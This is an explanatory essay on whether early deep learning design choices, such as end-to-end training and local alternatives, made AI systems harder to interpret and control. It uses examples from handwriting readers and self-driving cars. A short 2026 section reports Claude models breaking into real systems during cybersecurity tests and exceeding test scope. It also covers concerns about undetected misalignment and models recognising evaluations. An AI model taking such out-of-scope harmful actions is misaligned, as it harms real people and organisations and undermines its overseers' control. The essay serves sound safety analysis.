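# Which early deep learning design choices made today's AI systems harder to understand and control

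## What it means to understand or control a trained network

In deep learning, people write a training procedure, which runs over many examples to set the numbers that determine what the software does. Deep learning underlies today's language models, image recognisers and many driving systems. Between the mid-1980s and the late 2010s, its researchers settled on four habits. They trained whole systems on one final objective, let each concept spread over many parts of a network, ranked methods by accuracy on benchmarks (shared tasks with a common dataset and score), and published their papers, code and often the trained systems. Whether these habits made AI systems harder to understand and control is an open question, and so is whether researchers could have chosen differently. Answering either question requires a description of what a network is and fairly strict definitions of "understand"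 and "control".

### A network with two weights

An artificial neural network consists of units, each holding a number, arranged in layers. The input layer takes in the data, the output layer gives the answer, and any layers between them are called hidden layers. Every connection between units has a weight, and training changes only these weights. To get a unit's value, the computer multiplies each value from the previous layer by the weight on its connection, adds the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

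A small example network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Its first weight is 0.5 and its second is 3. For an input of 2, the hidden unit's value is 0.5 × 2 = 1 (positive, so the bend leaves it unchanged), and the output is 3 × 1 = 3. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, commonly the squared difference between the output and the right answer. If the right answer is 5, the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4.

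Backpropagation is the procedure for working out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It starts at the output and works backwards:

- For each unit of increase in the output, the loss changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, so a higher output would reduce it.
- The second weight multiplies a hidden value of 1, so its own rate is −4 × 1 = −4.
- The hidden value reaches the output through a weight of 3, so its rate is −4 × 3 = −12.
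- The first weight multiplies an input of 2, so its rate is −12 × 2 = −24.

Training then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.74 and the second from 3 to 3.04. The same input now gives about 4.5, and the loss falls from 4 to about 0.25. Real training repeats this step over a very large number of examples.

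The hidden unit had no target of its own and was shaped only by the −12 passed back from the final error. The loss also doesn't determine a unique set of weights inside the network. Weights of 0.5 and 5 would turn an input of 2 into exactly 5, and so would weights of 2.5 and 1. A person can write down every solution for two weights, but large language models have billions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes people as specifying how these models learn, but not what they learn.

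Five dates mark the road from small networks to present ones:

- **1986:** Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation.
- **1998:** LeCun and colleagues described LeNet-5, a network for reading handwritten characters.
- **2006:** Hinton and colleagues made deeper networks trainable by pretraining them one layer at a time.
- **2012:** AlexNet, a deep network for recognising objects in photographs, beat its rivals in the ImageNet contest by a wide margin.
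- **2017:** Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is how far people can work out what a trained system computes and why it gave a particular output. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) acknowledges that the literature has no agreed technical definition, but says the rough meaning is not in dispute. *Explain To Decide* (2023) quotes a well-known definition from Doshi-Velez and Kim, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) treats interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. This last definition is more useful for a historical question because one can then ask whether a design choice increased or reduced interpretability.

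*Machine Learning Testing* also separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers other information people can derive from it. A short decision tree is transparent because each step compares one variable with a threshold, and a reader can follow the path to the answer. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives the example of START, an emergency triage scheme simple enough for ambulance crews to memorise and apply in seconds.

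Neural networks mostly need post-hoc interpretation, and the first well-known attempt succeeded. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a small network to tell whether a row of six on-or-off inputs read the same in both directions. They then found that, in each of the network's two hidden units, the incoming weights at mirrored positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetric row cancelled to zero. The three sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetric row could cancel. Nobody had programmed this method, but a person could read it from the weights and see that it was correct.

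That network had about a dozen weights to read. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what current models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

### Control as four abilities

Controllability is how far people can specify, predict, correct and withdraw a system's behaviour. A developer can have some of these abilities without others.

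Specifying behaviour means stating what is wanted so that the system does that, rather than something that merely completes the task as set. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to failures of operational security and partly to the models, including their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The evaluators wanted the models to solve the exercise within its bounds, but the models solved it without staying within them. The example is imperfect because anyone who believed the false briefing would have thought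 the targets were not real.

Prediction means saying in advance what a system will do in situations that nobody has tried. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a challenge in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately turned on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers learned this rate, about one in five, only after the event. Anthropic also found its own incidents afterwards, by searching old records. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed one case, and a later scan of about 481 million turned up nothing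 else as severe.

Correcting a system means changing one behaviour and leaving the others as they were. If a database lists a former prime minister as the current one, someone can fix the error by editing a single entry. The same error in a language model is harder to fix because different answers depend on the same weights. In the two-weight network, for example, the training step that moved the answer for an input of 2 from 3 to 4.5 also moved the answer for an input of 1 from 1.5 to about 2.25. Sharing weights also lets a network handle inputs that weren't in its training data, so it isn't purely a defect.

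Withdrawal means taking a system out of use. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in less than a day after users steered it into posting abuse. The company could do this because it controlled the computers Tay ran on. A developer that has let the public download a model's weights cannot shut down the copies other people run.

Interpretability plausibly helps with the first three of these, but the link is weaker than it looks. The survey by Barez and colleagues centres on whether understanding how models work actually makes them safer, and they consider it unclear whether present methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. A design choice could therefore have damaged interpretability without much effect on control, or the reverse.

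### Opacity older than deep learning

Some of the difficulty comes from learning itself. In the essay that proposed the imitation game, Turing (1950) suggested building a simple "child" machine and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind by hand. He wrote that the machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment and achieves it only with a struggle.

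Turing's account of learning fits the two-weight network rather well. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and thought there were probably a great many satisfactory solutions. A teacher who accepts one of them knows that it is satisfactory but may know little else about it.

Turing also described a small programme he had put on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. The programme involved no learning, and he could presumably have explained every line. A long record of past behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to the next case when the observer cannot see the mechanism.

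Turing made this remark 36 years before backpropagation caught on, so no decision made in 1986 or 2012 can be the whole cause of the problem. But his remark does not imply that all learning machines are equally hard to understand. He left open how much structure to build into the child machine, from as little as possible up to a complete system of logical inference. He also thought that rewards and punishments could be only part of its teaching, because they carry so little information, and he wanted a symbolic language for giving it orders. Decision trees can also be learned, yet a person can read a small one from top to bottom.

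Bau also draws on the "no free lunch" theorem of Wolpert and Macready, which holds that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that succeeds on real problems does so because its assumptions suit them, and designers have to choose those assumptions. Their choices could increase or limit the opacity that learning brings.

### Why it matters in 2026

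Developers now have to argue publicly that their models are safe, but they cannot read the models' aims off the weights. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (a model consistently pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) is very unlikely. The report cites experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how the company trained the models in question, and an alignment assessment of those models. It also acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise more often that they are being evaluated, than Anthropic believes.

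METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say the company redacted nothing and no conclusion changed.

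Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much fuller access to company data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. As models become more capable, the case for their safety can rest less on their limits and has to rest more on what people can understand and control. Neither review traces the shortfall in understanding and control to design choices of earlier decades, so that connection needs separate evidence.

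### Three questions for each design choice

Asking three questions about each of the four habits makes it harder to blame a habit for a present difficulty just because the habit came earlier.

To attribute a harm to a design choice, we need a mechanism that leads from one to the other. Showing that the choice spread while systems were becoming more opaque is not enough, because networks were also growing from a dozen weights to billions, and size alone would make almost any program harder to read. The two-weight network illustrates a possible mechanism. Training on the final error alone leaves the hidden unit's function unspecified, so there is nothing to check its value against. Experiments can test whether that matters much in a large system.

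It matters whether anyone argued for an alternative at the time. If researchers knew of no other way to proceed, they did not make a choice in any useful sense, and the criticism is hindsight. If critics had published a rival method, one can ask why the field passed it over and whether the reasons were good.

*Would the alternative have performed well enough for people to use it?* A readable system that does the job badly is likely to lose its users to an opaque one that does it well, which leaves the systems in use no easier to understand or control. This is the hardest of the three questions to answer. Researchers at the time judged the alternatives with the computers and data they had, and fewer people worked on improving the neglected methods, so a poor result in 1995 or 2010 does not show how well a method would have done with equal effort. The best evidence tends to come from people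 who have since built the alternative with modern resources and measured how well it performs.

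## Training a whole system on one final objective

In the 1990s, engineers usually built a document reader out of modules, each with a stated job and an output someone could check. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the usual four. A field locator found the regions worth reading, such as the amount on a cheque. A segmenter cut each region into images of candidate characters, and a recogniser labelled and scored each image. A contextual postprocessor then picked the best reading that a grammar allowed.

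Engineers tuned each module separately. They trained the recogniser, for example, on labelled images of characters that someone had already cut out. After assembling the system, they adjusted some of its parameters by hand to improve overall performance, which LeCun and colleagues called "extremely tedious, time consuming, and almost certainly suboptimal". One difficulty was that real segmenters made bad cuts, which the recogniser had to learn to reject. To train the recogniser separately to do this, people would have had to label the fragments, which was hard to do consistently because the right half of a 4 could be labelled as a 1 or as no character.

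The alternative, end-to-end training, adjusts all the modules together to reduce a single measure of error in the final answer. Backpropagation works through modules as it does through layers of units, provided that each module's output varies smoothly with its inputs and parameters almost everywhere. The only label the system needs is the correct word, so nobody has to mark where one character ends and the next begins.

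LeCun and colleagues measured the benefit of training the whole system together on handwriting entered with a pen. They first trained a recogniser on about 100,000 isolated characters, then trained the whole system on 3,500 lower-case words and tested it on 881 words by other writers. One version of the system swept the recogniser across the whole word, and the other first proposed where to cut the word into characters.

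| System | Word error before and after joint training | Character error before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping, no dictionary | 38% → 26% | 12.4% → 8.2% |
| Cutting, no dictionary | 22.5% → 17% | 8.5% → 6.3% |
| Cutting, 25,461-word dictionary | 4.6% → 3.2% | 2.0% → 1.4% |

Word errors fell by roughly a quarter to a third. These figures may overstate the benefit of joint training, because the second stage also gave the system 3,500 more examples of the kind of text in the test.

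The commercial cheque reader in the same paper is weaker evidence about end-to-end training, because LeCun and colleagues considered joint training only a minor factor in its improvement over its predecessor. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the reader read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%, while its predecessor had read 68% correctly with the same error rate. They attributed the improvement to a bigger recogniser with more training data, better use of the grammar, and a design that was easier to adjust. Joint training had covered only a small subset of the parameters. Banks began using the reader in 1996, and LeCun, Bottou and colleagues later estimated in *Energy-Based Models for Sequence Labeling* that it processed 10% of all cheques written in the United States.

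### What the final error leaves open

Suppose a system has two modules, f and g. The module f turns an input x into an intermediate signal h = f(x), and g turns that signal into the answer y = g(h). If L is the loss, the chain rule gives the rate at which L responds to each module's weights:

- **Weights of g:** dL/dw_g = dL/dy × dy/dw_g
- **Weights of f:** dL/dw_f = dL/dy × dy/dh × dh/dw_f

The factor dy/dh measures how g currently responds to changes in h. As with the hidden unit in the two-weight network, no term compares h with a target value.

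This leaves room for relabelling. Let P be any invertible map, meaning a transformation that another map, P⁻¹, exactly undoes. Replace f with P∘f (apply f, then P) and replace g with g∘P⁻¹. The new system computes

g(P⁻¹(P(f(x)))) = g(f(x)),

which is the same answer for every input, and so the same loss on every example. Only the intermediate signal has changed, from h to P(h).

For example, suppose f reads a cheque and passes on two numbers, the dollars d and the cents c, and g computes the total in cents as 100d + c. A cheque for $12.30 gives the signal (12, 30) and the answer 1,230. Now let P replace the pair with its sum and difference, (d + c, d − c). The signal becomes (42, −18), and the matching second module multiplies these numbers by 50.5 and 49.5 and adds the results. The answer is 2,121 − 891 = 1,230, as before.

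The two systems are equally accurate, but an engineer would find the original much easier to check and correct. In the original system, the signal shows that the reader read the cents as 30. In the relabelled system, neither number is a count of dollars or cents. If the engineer sets the second number to zero to ignore the cents, the original system gives 1,200, as intended, but the relabelled one gives 2,121.

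The objective permits an unreadable signal, but this argument doesn't show that training will produce one. The relabelled signal also holds the same information, so someone with enough labelled cheques could work out P and undo it. And real modules can't implement every P. If f ends by replacing negative numbers with zero, for example, its signal can never be (42, −18). Shuffling the units within a layer is still possible, and *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) points out that it changes neither the loss nor the most common penalties on weights. Shuffling does little harm by itself, since the number for the cents just moves to another unit.

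Still, when a task has natural parts, solutions that keep those parts separate seem to be rare. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes these modular solutions as a "vanishingly small" part of the space of all solutions. A training procedure that doesn't favor them would seldom find one by chance.

### Labels that survived joint training

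In the early end-to-end systems, much of the data passed between modules still had a meaning that the designers had chosen. *Global Training of Document Processing Systems using Graph Transformer Networks* (Bottou, Le Cun and Bengio, 1997) introduced a design in which modules pass each other graphs instead of fixed-length lists of numbers. In the cheque reader, the segmenter produces a graph with a link for each piece of ink that could be a character. The recogniser replaces each link with 96 new ones, one for each of 95 printable characters and one for rubbish. Each new link has a penalty, with higher penalties for worse matches. The grammar then removes any path whose characters can't form an amount of money, and the system picks the remaining path with the lowest total penalty.

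Joint training lowers the penalties on correct readings relative to competing readings. It changes how readily the recogniser calls a piece of ink a 3, but the link labelled "3" still represents that reading. After a misread cheque, an engineer can look up which cuts the system considered and how it scored each character. The labels keep their meanings because the system reads the final amount directly from them, so a recogniser that swapped its 3s and 8s would produce wrong amounts.

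The simplest training rule only lowered the penalty of the correct reading, so a recogniser could reach the minimum loss by ignoring the image and giving every character the same low penalty. LeCun and colleagues called this the collapse problem and avoided it by fixing the recogniser's output codes in advance, or by also raising the penalties of competing readings. The recogniser itself was a neural network, LeNet-5, whose hidden layers had no labels. When more of a system's work happens inside one network, less of it passes through a labelled graph.

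### Glasmachers's experiments

*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) tested what happens when engineers design a system in modules but train it as a whole. The basic module was a tiny network with 94 weights. It took in one of ten symbols, passed it through four hidden units and had to output the same symbol. A single module learned this task easily.

He then stacked modules in a chain, so that the symbol had to pass through all of them intact, and trained the chain on its final output. The training effort rose about tenfold with each extra module, up to four. With five modules, eight of ten runs reached the limit of a billion gradient computations without solving the task, although the whole network had fewer than 500 weights. Making all the modules share one set of weights didn't help.

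He also added these modules to a working recogniser of handwritten digits, which by itself was right about 99.3% of the time. With one extra module, accuracy fell slightly, to nearly 99%, and training took much longer. With two, only three of ten runs learned to classify all ten digits, and with three, only one did. With four, learning failed entirely and the weights stayed close to their random starting values. The four-module version still failed when the recogniser started with well-tuned image filters, although training left those filters intact.

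In a planning task with a more realistic division of labour, a simulated robot had to choose five moves in advance to reach a goal on a small grid. One module learned to predict the results of moves, and another learned to choose them. When Glasmachers trained the modules together, they succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot ended up turning on the spot, which avoided penalties. Each module learned flawlessly when he trained it separately, and he suggested training the predictor on random moves before training the chooser.

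Glasmachers predicted from these results that end-to-end learning in its current form would not remain the only way to train networks as they became more complex. He acknowledged that the prediction was unproven and that his test problems were somewhat contrived. As a claim about scaling, the prediction has not held up well. Duan and Príncipe (2021), in *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation*, say that improvements such as residual connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, made it possible to train networks thousands of layers deep end to end. Glasmachers's chains had no residual connections, and every module forced the signal through four units.

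His observation about roles doesn't depend on scaling. A designer may intend one part of a network for vision and another for memory or planning, but the training procedure doesn't account for these intentions. As he wrote, "nothing enforces" that a module learns its role and only that role, and the opacity of large networks makes this hard to check. A network can therefore train successfully and still divide the work in a way its designers didn't plan. The same problem affects larger networks with better connections and systems that learn from rewards for their final result.

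Glasmachers knew of no general way to train modules in isolation across many tasks, and he described finding a method that takes a network's structure into account as a grand challenge.

### Training one part at a time

The best-known alternative in the years before AlexNet was greedy layer-wise pretraining, the method behind the deeper networks of 2006. Engineers trained the first layer alone, for example to encode its input so that a temporary decoder could rebuild it. They then froze that layer and trained the next one on its output. The method is called "greedy" because it optimizes each layer for its own task, without regard to what later layers will need. Engineers usually then fine-tuned the whole stack on labelled examples, using backpropagation.

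Glasmachers described such training as the exact opposite of end-to-end learning. He noted that by 2017 researchers widely considered it obsolete, and said it usually performed worse because it used no labels or rewards.

Later methods introduced the labels earlier. Duan and Príncipe surveyed methods that give each part of a network a local objective, such as helping a small classifier, discarded after training, predict the right label, or placing examples of different classes far apart. They call these parts modules, but "blocks" is a better name because each is just a run of consecutive layers with no stated job except its local objective.

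Networks trained in a few thick blocks were about as accurate as those trained end to end. On ImageNet, the image network VGG-11 scored 67.6% when trained in three-layer blocks and 67.9% when trained end to end. ResNet-152 scored 74.5% in two blocks and 74.4% end to end. Performance usually dropped when researchers cut a network into many thin blocks, possibly because the early blocks discarded information that later ones needed.

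In *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels*, Duan, Yu and Príncipe (2020) wanted to apply software engineering's testing practices to neural networks. They argued that when an end-to-end network performs badly, people can't in practice trace the fault to one design choice. With their method, engineers train the first block, freeze it and can test it before training the second. They proved that, under certain conditions, training two blocks this way reaches the same optimum as training them together. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the second block reached 94.88% accuracy with only ten labelled images, one per class.

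These results came years after AlexNet. Someone who wanted a competitive image recogniser in 2012 probably had no locally trained method of similar accuracy. The comparison shows that local training could be made to work on images, but not that the field ignored a good option.

### Would local training have made networks readable?

Local training gives engineers something to test at each layer, but it doesn't assign a meaning to any particular unit, because the relabelling argument still applies. If a layer is trained so that a decoder can rebuild the input, P can scramble the layer's output and the decoder can start by applying P⁻¹, and the reconstruction will be just as good. An objective that pushes classes apart has a similar weakness, because rotating all the points leaves the distances between them unchanged. Duan and Príncipe thought that local objectives gave users full and direct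 control over what a hidden layer represents, but they also wrote that little was known about what such layers learn.

Evidence from language models is recent and mixed. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) reports on models of 125 million and 400 million parameters, trained in two or four blocks. Each block had to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) through its own temporary output layers. The smaller model had a loss of 2.771 when trained end to end. With the simplest output layers, its loss was 0.046 higher when trained in two blocks and 0.132 higher in four. The smallest gap in the study was 0.017, or about 0.6%, for a two-block version of the smaller model whose first block also had to predict the token after next.

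The first block alone predicted almost as well as the whole stack. Moon and colleagues call this "representation myopia". Each block had learned to predict the next token itself and did little to prepare useful input for the blocks above it. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a sensible division of labour inside the network, although each configuration was trained only once.

They also tried an objective that required each block to pick out its own future states from a set of decoys. The blocks met it by encoding each token's position in the text, and the model's final loss stalled at about 7.25 instead of about 2.9. When they blocked that shortcut and added next-token prediction, the blocks combined position with clues about which document the text came from. Designers who give parts of a model more local objectives still have to find objectives that those parts can't satisfy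 in useless ways.

In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the performance of end-to-end training, and at a larger scale, with models of up to 2 billion parameters. Every block in these models predicts tokens through a copy of one readout, the final map from internal signals to words, and only the last block's error changes this readout. At 2 billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 20.93 with end-to-end training, 21.57 with two blocks and 22.21 with four. The temporary parts of the two-block versions added 11–13% to the computation per token, and the training runs were short, at 15 billion tokens.

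The shared readout also made the intermediate layers easier to read. In a small model, Yin and colleagues applied the final readout directly to each block's output and compared the block's top prediction with an end-to-end model's. The two agreed about 60–75% of the time from the first block onwards. When each block had trained with its own private readout instead, agreement stayed near 10–25% until the last block. Both versions used local training, so the difference came from sharing the readout. Earlier language models that can stop at an intermediate layer also share a readout but train end to end, so this kind of readability may not require giving up the single objective. It is limited to showing the model's top prediction at each block, and doesn't show how the units produced it.

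In a test that bears on relabelling, Yin and colleagues rotated the shared readout differently for each block. This left the range of possible predictions unchanged, but perplexity rose by up to 13.3, apparently because each block receives its signal from the one below and had to convert it to fit its own readout. Two arrangements that allow the same predictions can therefore differ considerably in how well they train. Training seems to favour a consistent code within a network, though people can't necessarily read that code.

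*DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025) reports that independently trained blocks matched end-to-end training on several kinds of transformer. But Moon and colleagues point out that the method trains language models to remove artificial noise rather than predict the next token, so its scores aren't comparable with theirs. The method was meant to save memory, which was also a main aim of the other two language-model projects.

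Researchers who want readable parts have mostly kept end-to-end training and added a second pressure. Liu and colleagues penalise long connections, so that units that work together end up near each other and a person can see the groups in a drawing of the network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this to networks that learn from rewards, and adds ways to find the groups and work out what they do. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* shows that noise during training, or an equivalent penalty, steers networks towards the rare modular solutions. When training data were scarce, those networks also handled unfamiliar inputs much better than fully connected ones. Networks trained on a single final objective can thus have a visible division of labour if designers add a pressure towards it. However, Liu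 and colleagues demonstrated their method on simple tasks, and it is much less clear what groups to expect in a language model.

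## Self-driving cars as a test of modular and end-to-end design

Companies have put both modular and end-to-end systems on public roads, which makes driving a better test of the two designs than digits or toy grids. A modular car has separate software for perception (what is nearby), prediction (what it will do next), planning and control. An end-to-end car learns the whole path from sensors to driving actions, often by copying human drivers. According to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), modules make a car easier to interpret and control, but errors build up as one module passes its output to the next. The comparison is imperfect because companies also differ in their sensors, maps and the places they drive.

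### ALVINN and the bridge

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, the first well-known neural network to steer a road vehicle, in the late 1980s. He trained it on 1,200 artificial road images, and it then drove a van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second (Pomerleau, 1989). His colleagues' hand-written vision software drove the same course twice as fast, but it had taken many months to develop and tune, while ALVINN trained in half an hour once the image generator existed. Pomerleau considered it an advantage that the data, not the programmer, determined which image features mattered.

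By the time of Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), ALVINN could learn from a few minutes of watching a person drive. The thesis describes a version with four hidden units that trained on two miles of divided highway. It drove for about four miles, then swerved at a bridge, and the safety driver had to take over.

To find the cause, Pomerleau drew each hidden unit's incoming weights as a picture laid out like the camera image. Many of the largest weights were in the upper corners, where the training images had shown grass beside the road. The size of the grass patch was a good indicator of how far the van had drifted, so the network steered by it and largely ignored the centre and bottom of the image. On the bridge, a concrete barrier took the place of the grass. In test images where a guardrail replaced the grass, the average steering error more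 than doubled. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) reports that Pomerleau found the explanation only after extensively testing the network's responses to different images.

Pomerleau first added random speckle to the training images, but this made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane markings and left the grass visible. He then added or recoloured whole patches of the image, mostly near the edges, so the grass was no longer a reliable cue. The retrained network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles before a change in the road's width disrupted its steering. Pomerleau doubted that longer training drives would have worked as well. Bridges are rare, so a network can lower its total error by following the grass, even though this occasionally causes a large mistake.

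Weight pictures could miss problems even in networks this small. One network had been trained without any left turns, but its pictures gave little sign that anything was wrong. Pomerleau presented it with roads at many positions and angles, multiplied each hidden unit's response by its weight to the correct steering output, and added up the results. The totals showed that the network suppressed the correct output whenever the road required a left turn.

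ALVINN's history is evidence for both sides. The training objective didn't specify lane markings, and the network learned a cue that fitted the training data but failed on the bridge. But one person diagnosed and corrected the fault using pictures of fewer than 4,000 image weights.

The complete vehicle was also only partly end-to-end. A road-following network couldn't determine which road to take at a junction, so the vehicle used hand-written rules and an annotated map to select among several networks. The rules also gave the obstacle-avoidance network priority whenever it output a sharp turn. With this arrangement, the van followed a half-mile route through a suburb and stopped one metre from its destination.

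### The 2016 argument for modules

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argued that an end-to-end car could need vastly more data than a modular one, even just to validate it. Both worked for Mobileye, which sells modular driving systems, so they had a commercial interest in the answer.

Suppose a car is acceptable if it fails in at most a fraction ε of situations. A car that fails at twice that rate will fail on average once every 1/(2ε) situations. A much shorter test will probably show no failures for either car, so it can't distinguish them. Validation therefore needs on the order of 1/ε examples, or about a million if the allowed failure rate is one in a million.

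In a modular car, an accident may require several faults at once. For example, the camera software and the radar software might both have to miss the same vehicle while it is in a dangerous position. Call the faults z₁ to z_T, and suppose that the earlier faults raise the probability of each later one by at most a factor c. Then

P(failure) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T).

If the faults are fully independent, c can be 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua took three faults with rates of 10⁻⁶ each and set c at 1.1, which gives 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

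Engineers can measure the three rates separately. By the paper's theorem, if about 23 million examples contain none of the faults, engineers can be 99% confident that each rate is below one in a million. Confirming the combined rate by testing the whole car would take nearly 10¹⁸ examples.

The bound for the whole car has one more term, the chance that the car fails even though every module has worked. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assumed that this chance was close to zero and gave a burst tyre as an example of such a failure. Their assumption seems optimistic, since modules can each meet their specification and still produce a bad decision together.

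### Shared faults

This argument depends on the value of c. If the three faults have a single cause and always occur together, the second is certain once the first has happened, so c has to be a million. The first fault doesn't depend on an earlier one, so the bound needs only two factors of c and becomes (10⁶)² × 10⁻¹⁸ = 10⁻⁶. Three modules then give no more protection than one, and the advantage over end-to-end validation disappears.

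Even if a shared cause disables all three safeguards only once in a billion situations, the failure rate can't be lower than 10⁻⁹, about 750 million times the calculated figure. Test data can't easily rule out such a cause. Two independent faults that each occur once in a million examples would coincide about once in 10¹², so nobody could confirm a c of 1.1 by counting double failures, and the case for independence has to come from physics and engineering.

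The case that cameras and radar fail independently is fairly good for the sensors themselves. Glare and darkness can make a camera image unusable but have little effect on radar, and a misleading radar echo from a metal sign doesn't alter the camera image. The case is weaker for everything the sensors share. Heavy spray can degrade both sensors, detectors trained on similar scenes can both miss an unusual object, and both detectors normally feed the same planner.

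A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows that a car with working sensors can still fail because of the shared software that combines their data. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an Uber test car had detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier path each time the label changed. It was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Investigators could reconstruct the failure moment by moment because the car had recorded a label and a predicted path for each object. They would have learned much less from a record of only camera images and steering commands.

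Mobileye's later designs still rely on independence. In slides on its safety architecture, Mobileye describes a primary system that predicts where the lane is, a guardian that checks whether the prediction is valid, and a fallback that supplies another if it isn't. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail. There are three such pairs, so if each system fails independently with probability ε, the combined error is at most about 3ε². The design also avoids the extra unnecessary braking that simpler redundancy causes. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that a car that brakes whenever any one of three sensors triggers braking will brake unnecessarily about three times as often.

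### Thirteen readable numbers

A year before the Mobileye argument, *DeepDriving* (Chen, Seff and colleagues, 2015) proposed a middle course between modular and end-to-end design, called direct perception. It argued that modular cars worked out far more about a scene than driving required, and that steering angles were too weak a training signal. Behind a slow car, one driver waits, another passes on the left and a third passes on the right, so a network that copies drivers gets conflicting targets for nearly identical images.

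Their network turned each image into 13 numbers, including the car's angle to the road and its distances to lane markings and to the cars ahead. A short hand-written program did the driving. Its steering rule was

steering = C × (angle − distance from lane centre / road width),

where C depended on driving conditions. After a mistake, an engineer could compare the 13 numbers with the true distances and see whether the network or the program was at fault.

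In a racing game, the direct perception system drove without collisions. A network trained to go straight from image to steering followed empty roads easily but often hit other cars in traffic. Direct perception had an advantage in this comparison, because its network had about 485,000 training images and the image-to-steering network had little more than 80,000 from traffic.

Nvidia took an end-to-end approach instead. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network on about 72 hours of human driving to turn one camera image into a steering command. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in simulation, that would mean about twelve takeovers an hour.

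Bojarski and colleagues knew that they were giving up some interpretability. They wrote that people choose intermediate goals such as lane detection for ease of interpretation, which "doesn't automatically guarantee maximum system performance". They expected end-to-end training to perform better eventually, but they didn't test their car against a modular one. The outline of an unpaved road was visible in the network's first two layers, although nobody had trained it to find roads. However, they could not say which of its 250,000 parameters handled perception and which handled control, and they called for methods to verify its robustness.

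Later work combined the two approaches. In *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020) first trained a network to copy human driving. They then reused its internal signals to predict four readable values: whether there was a pedestrian hazard, a vehicle hazard or a red light, and the car's angle to its lane. A simple controller used those values to drive. In a simulator, this system outperformed purely end-to-end driving and needed relatively few labelled images. Using readable values didn't reduce performance there, although a simulator that can be driven with four values is much simpler than a city.

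### What companies had built by 2026

Tesla made the best-known move to end-to-end driving. Its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached ordinary customers in early 2024, described a single network trained on millions of video clips. The network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. The software still required a driver to supervise it.

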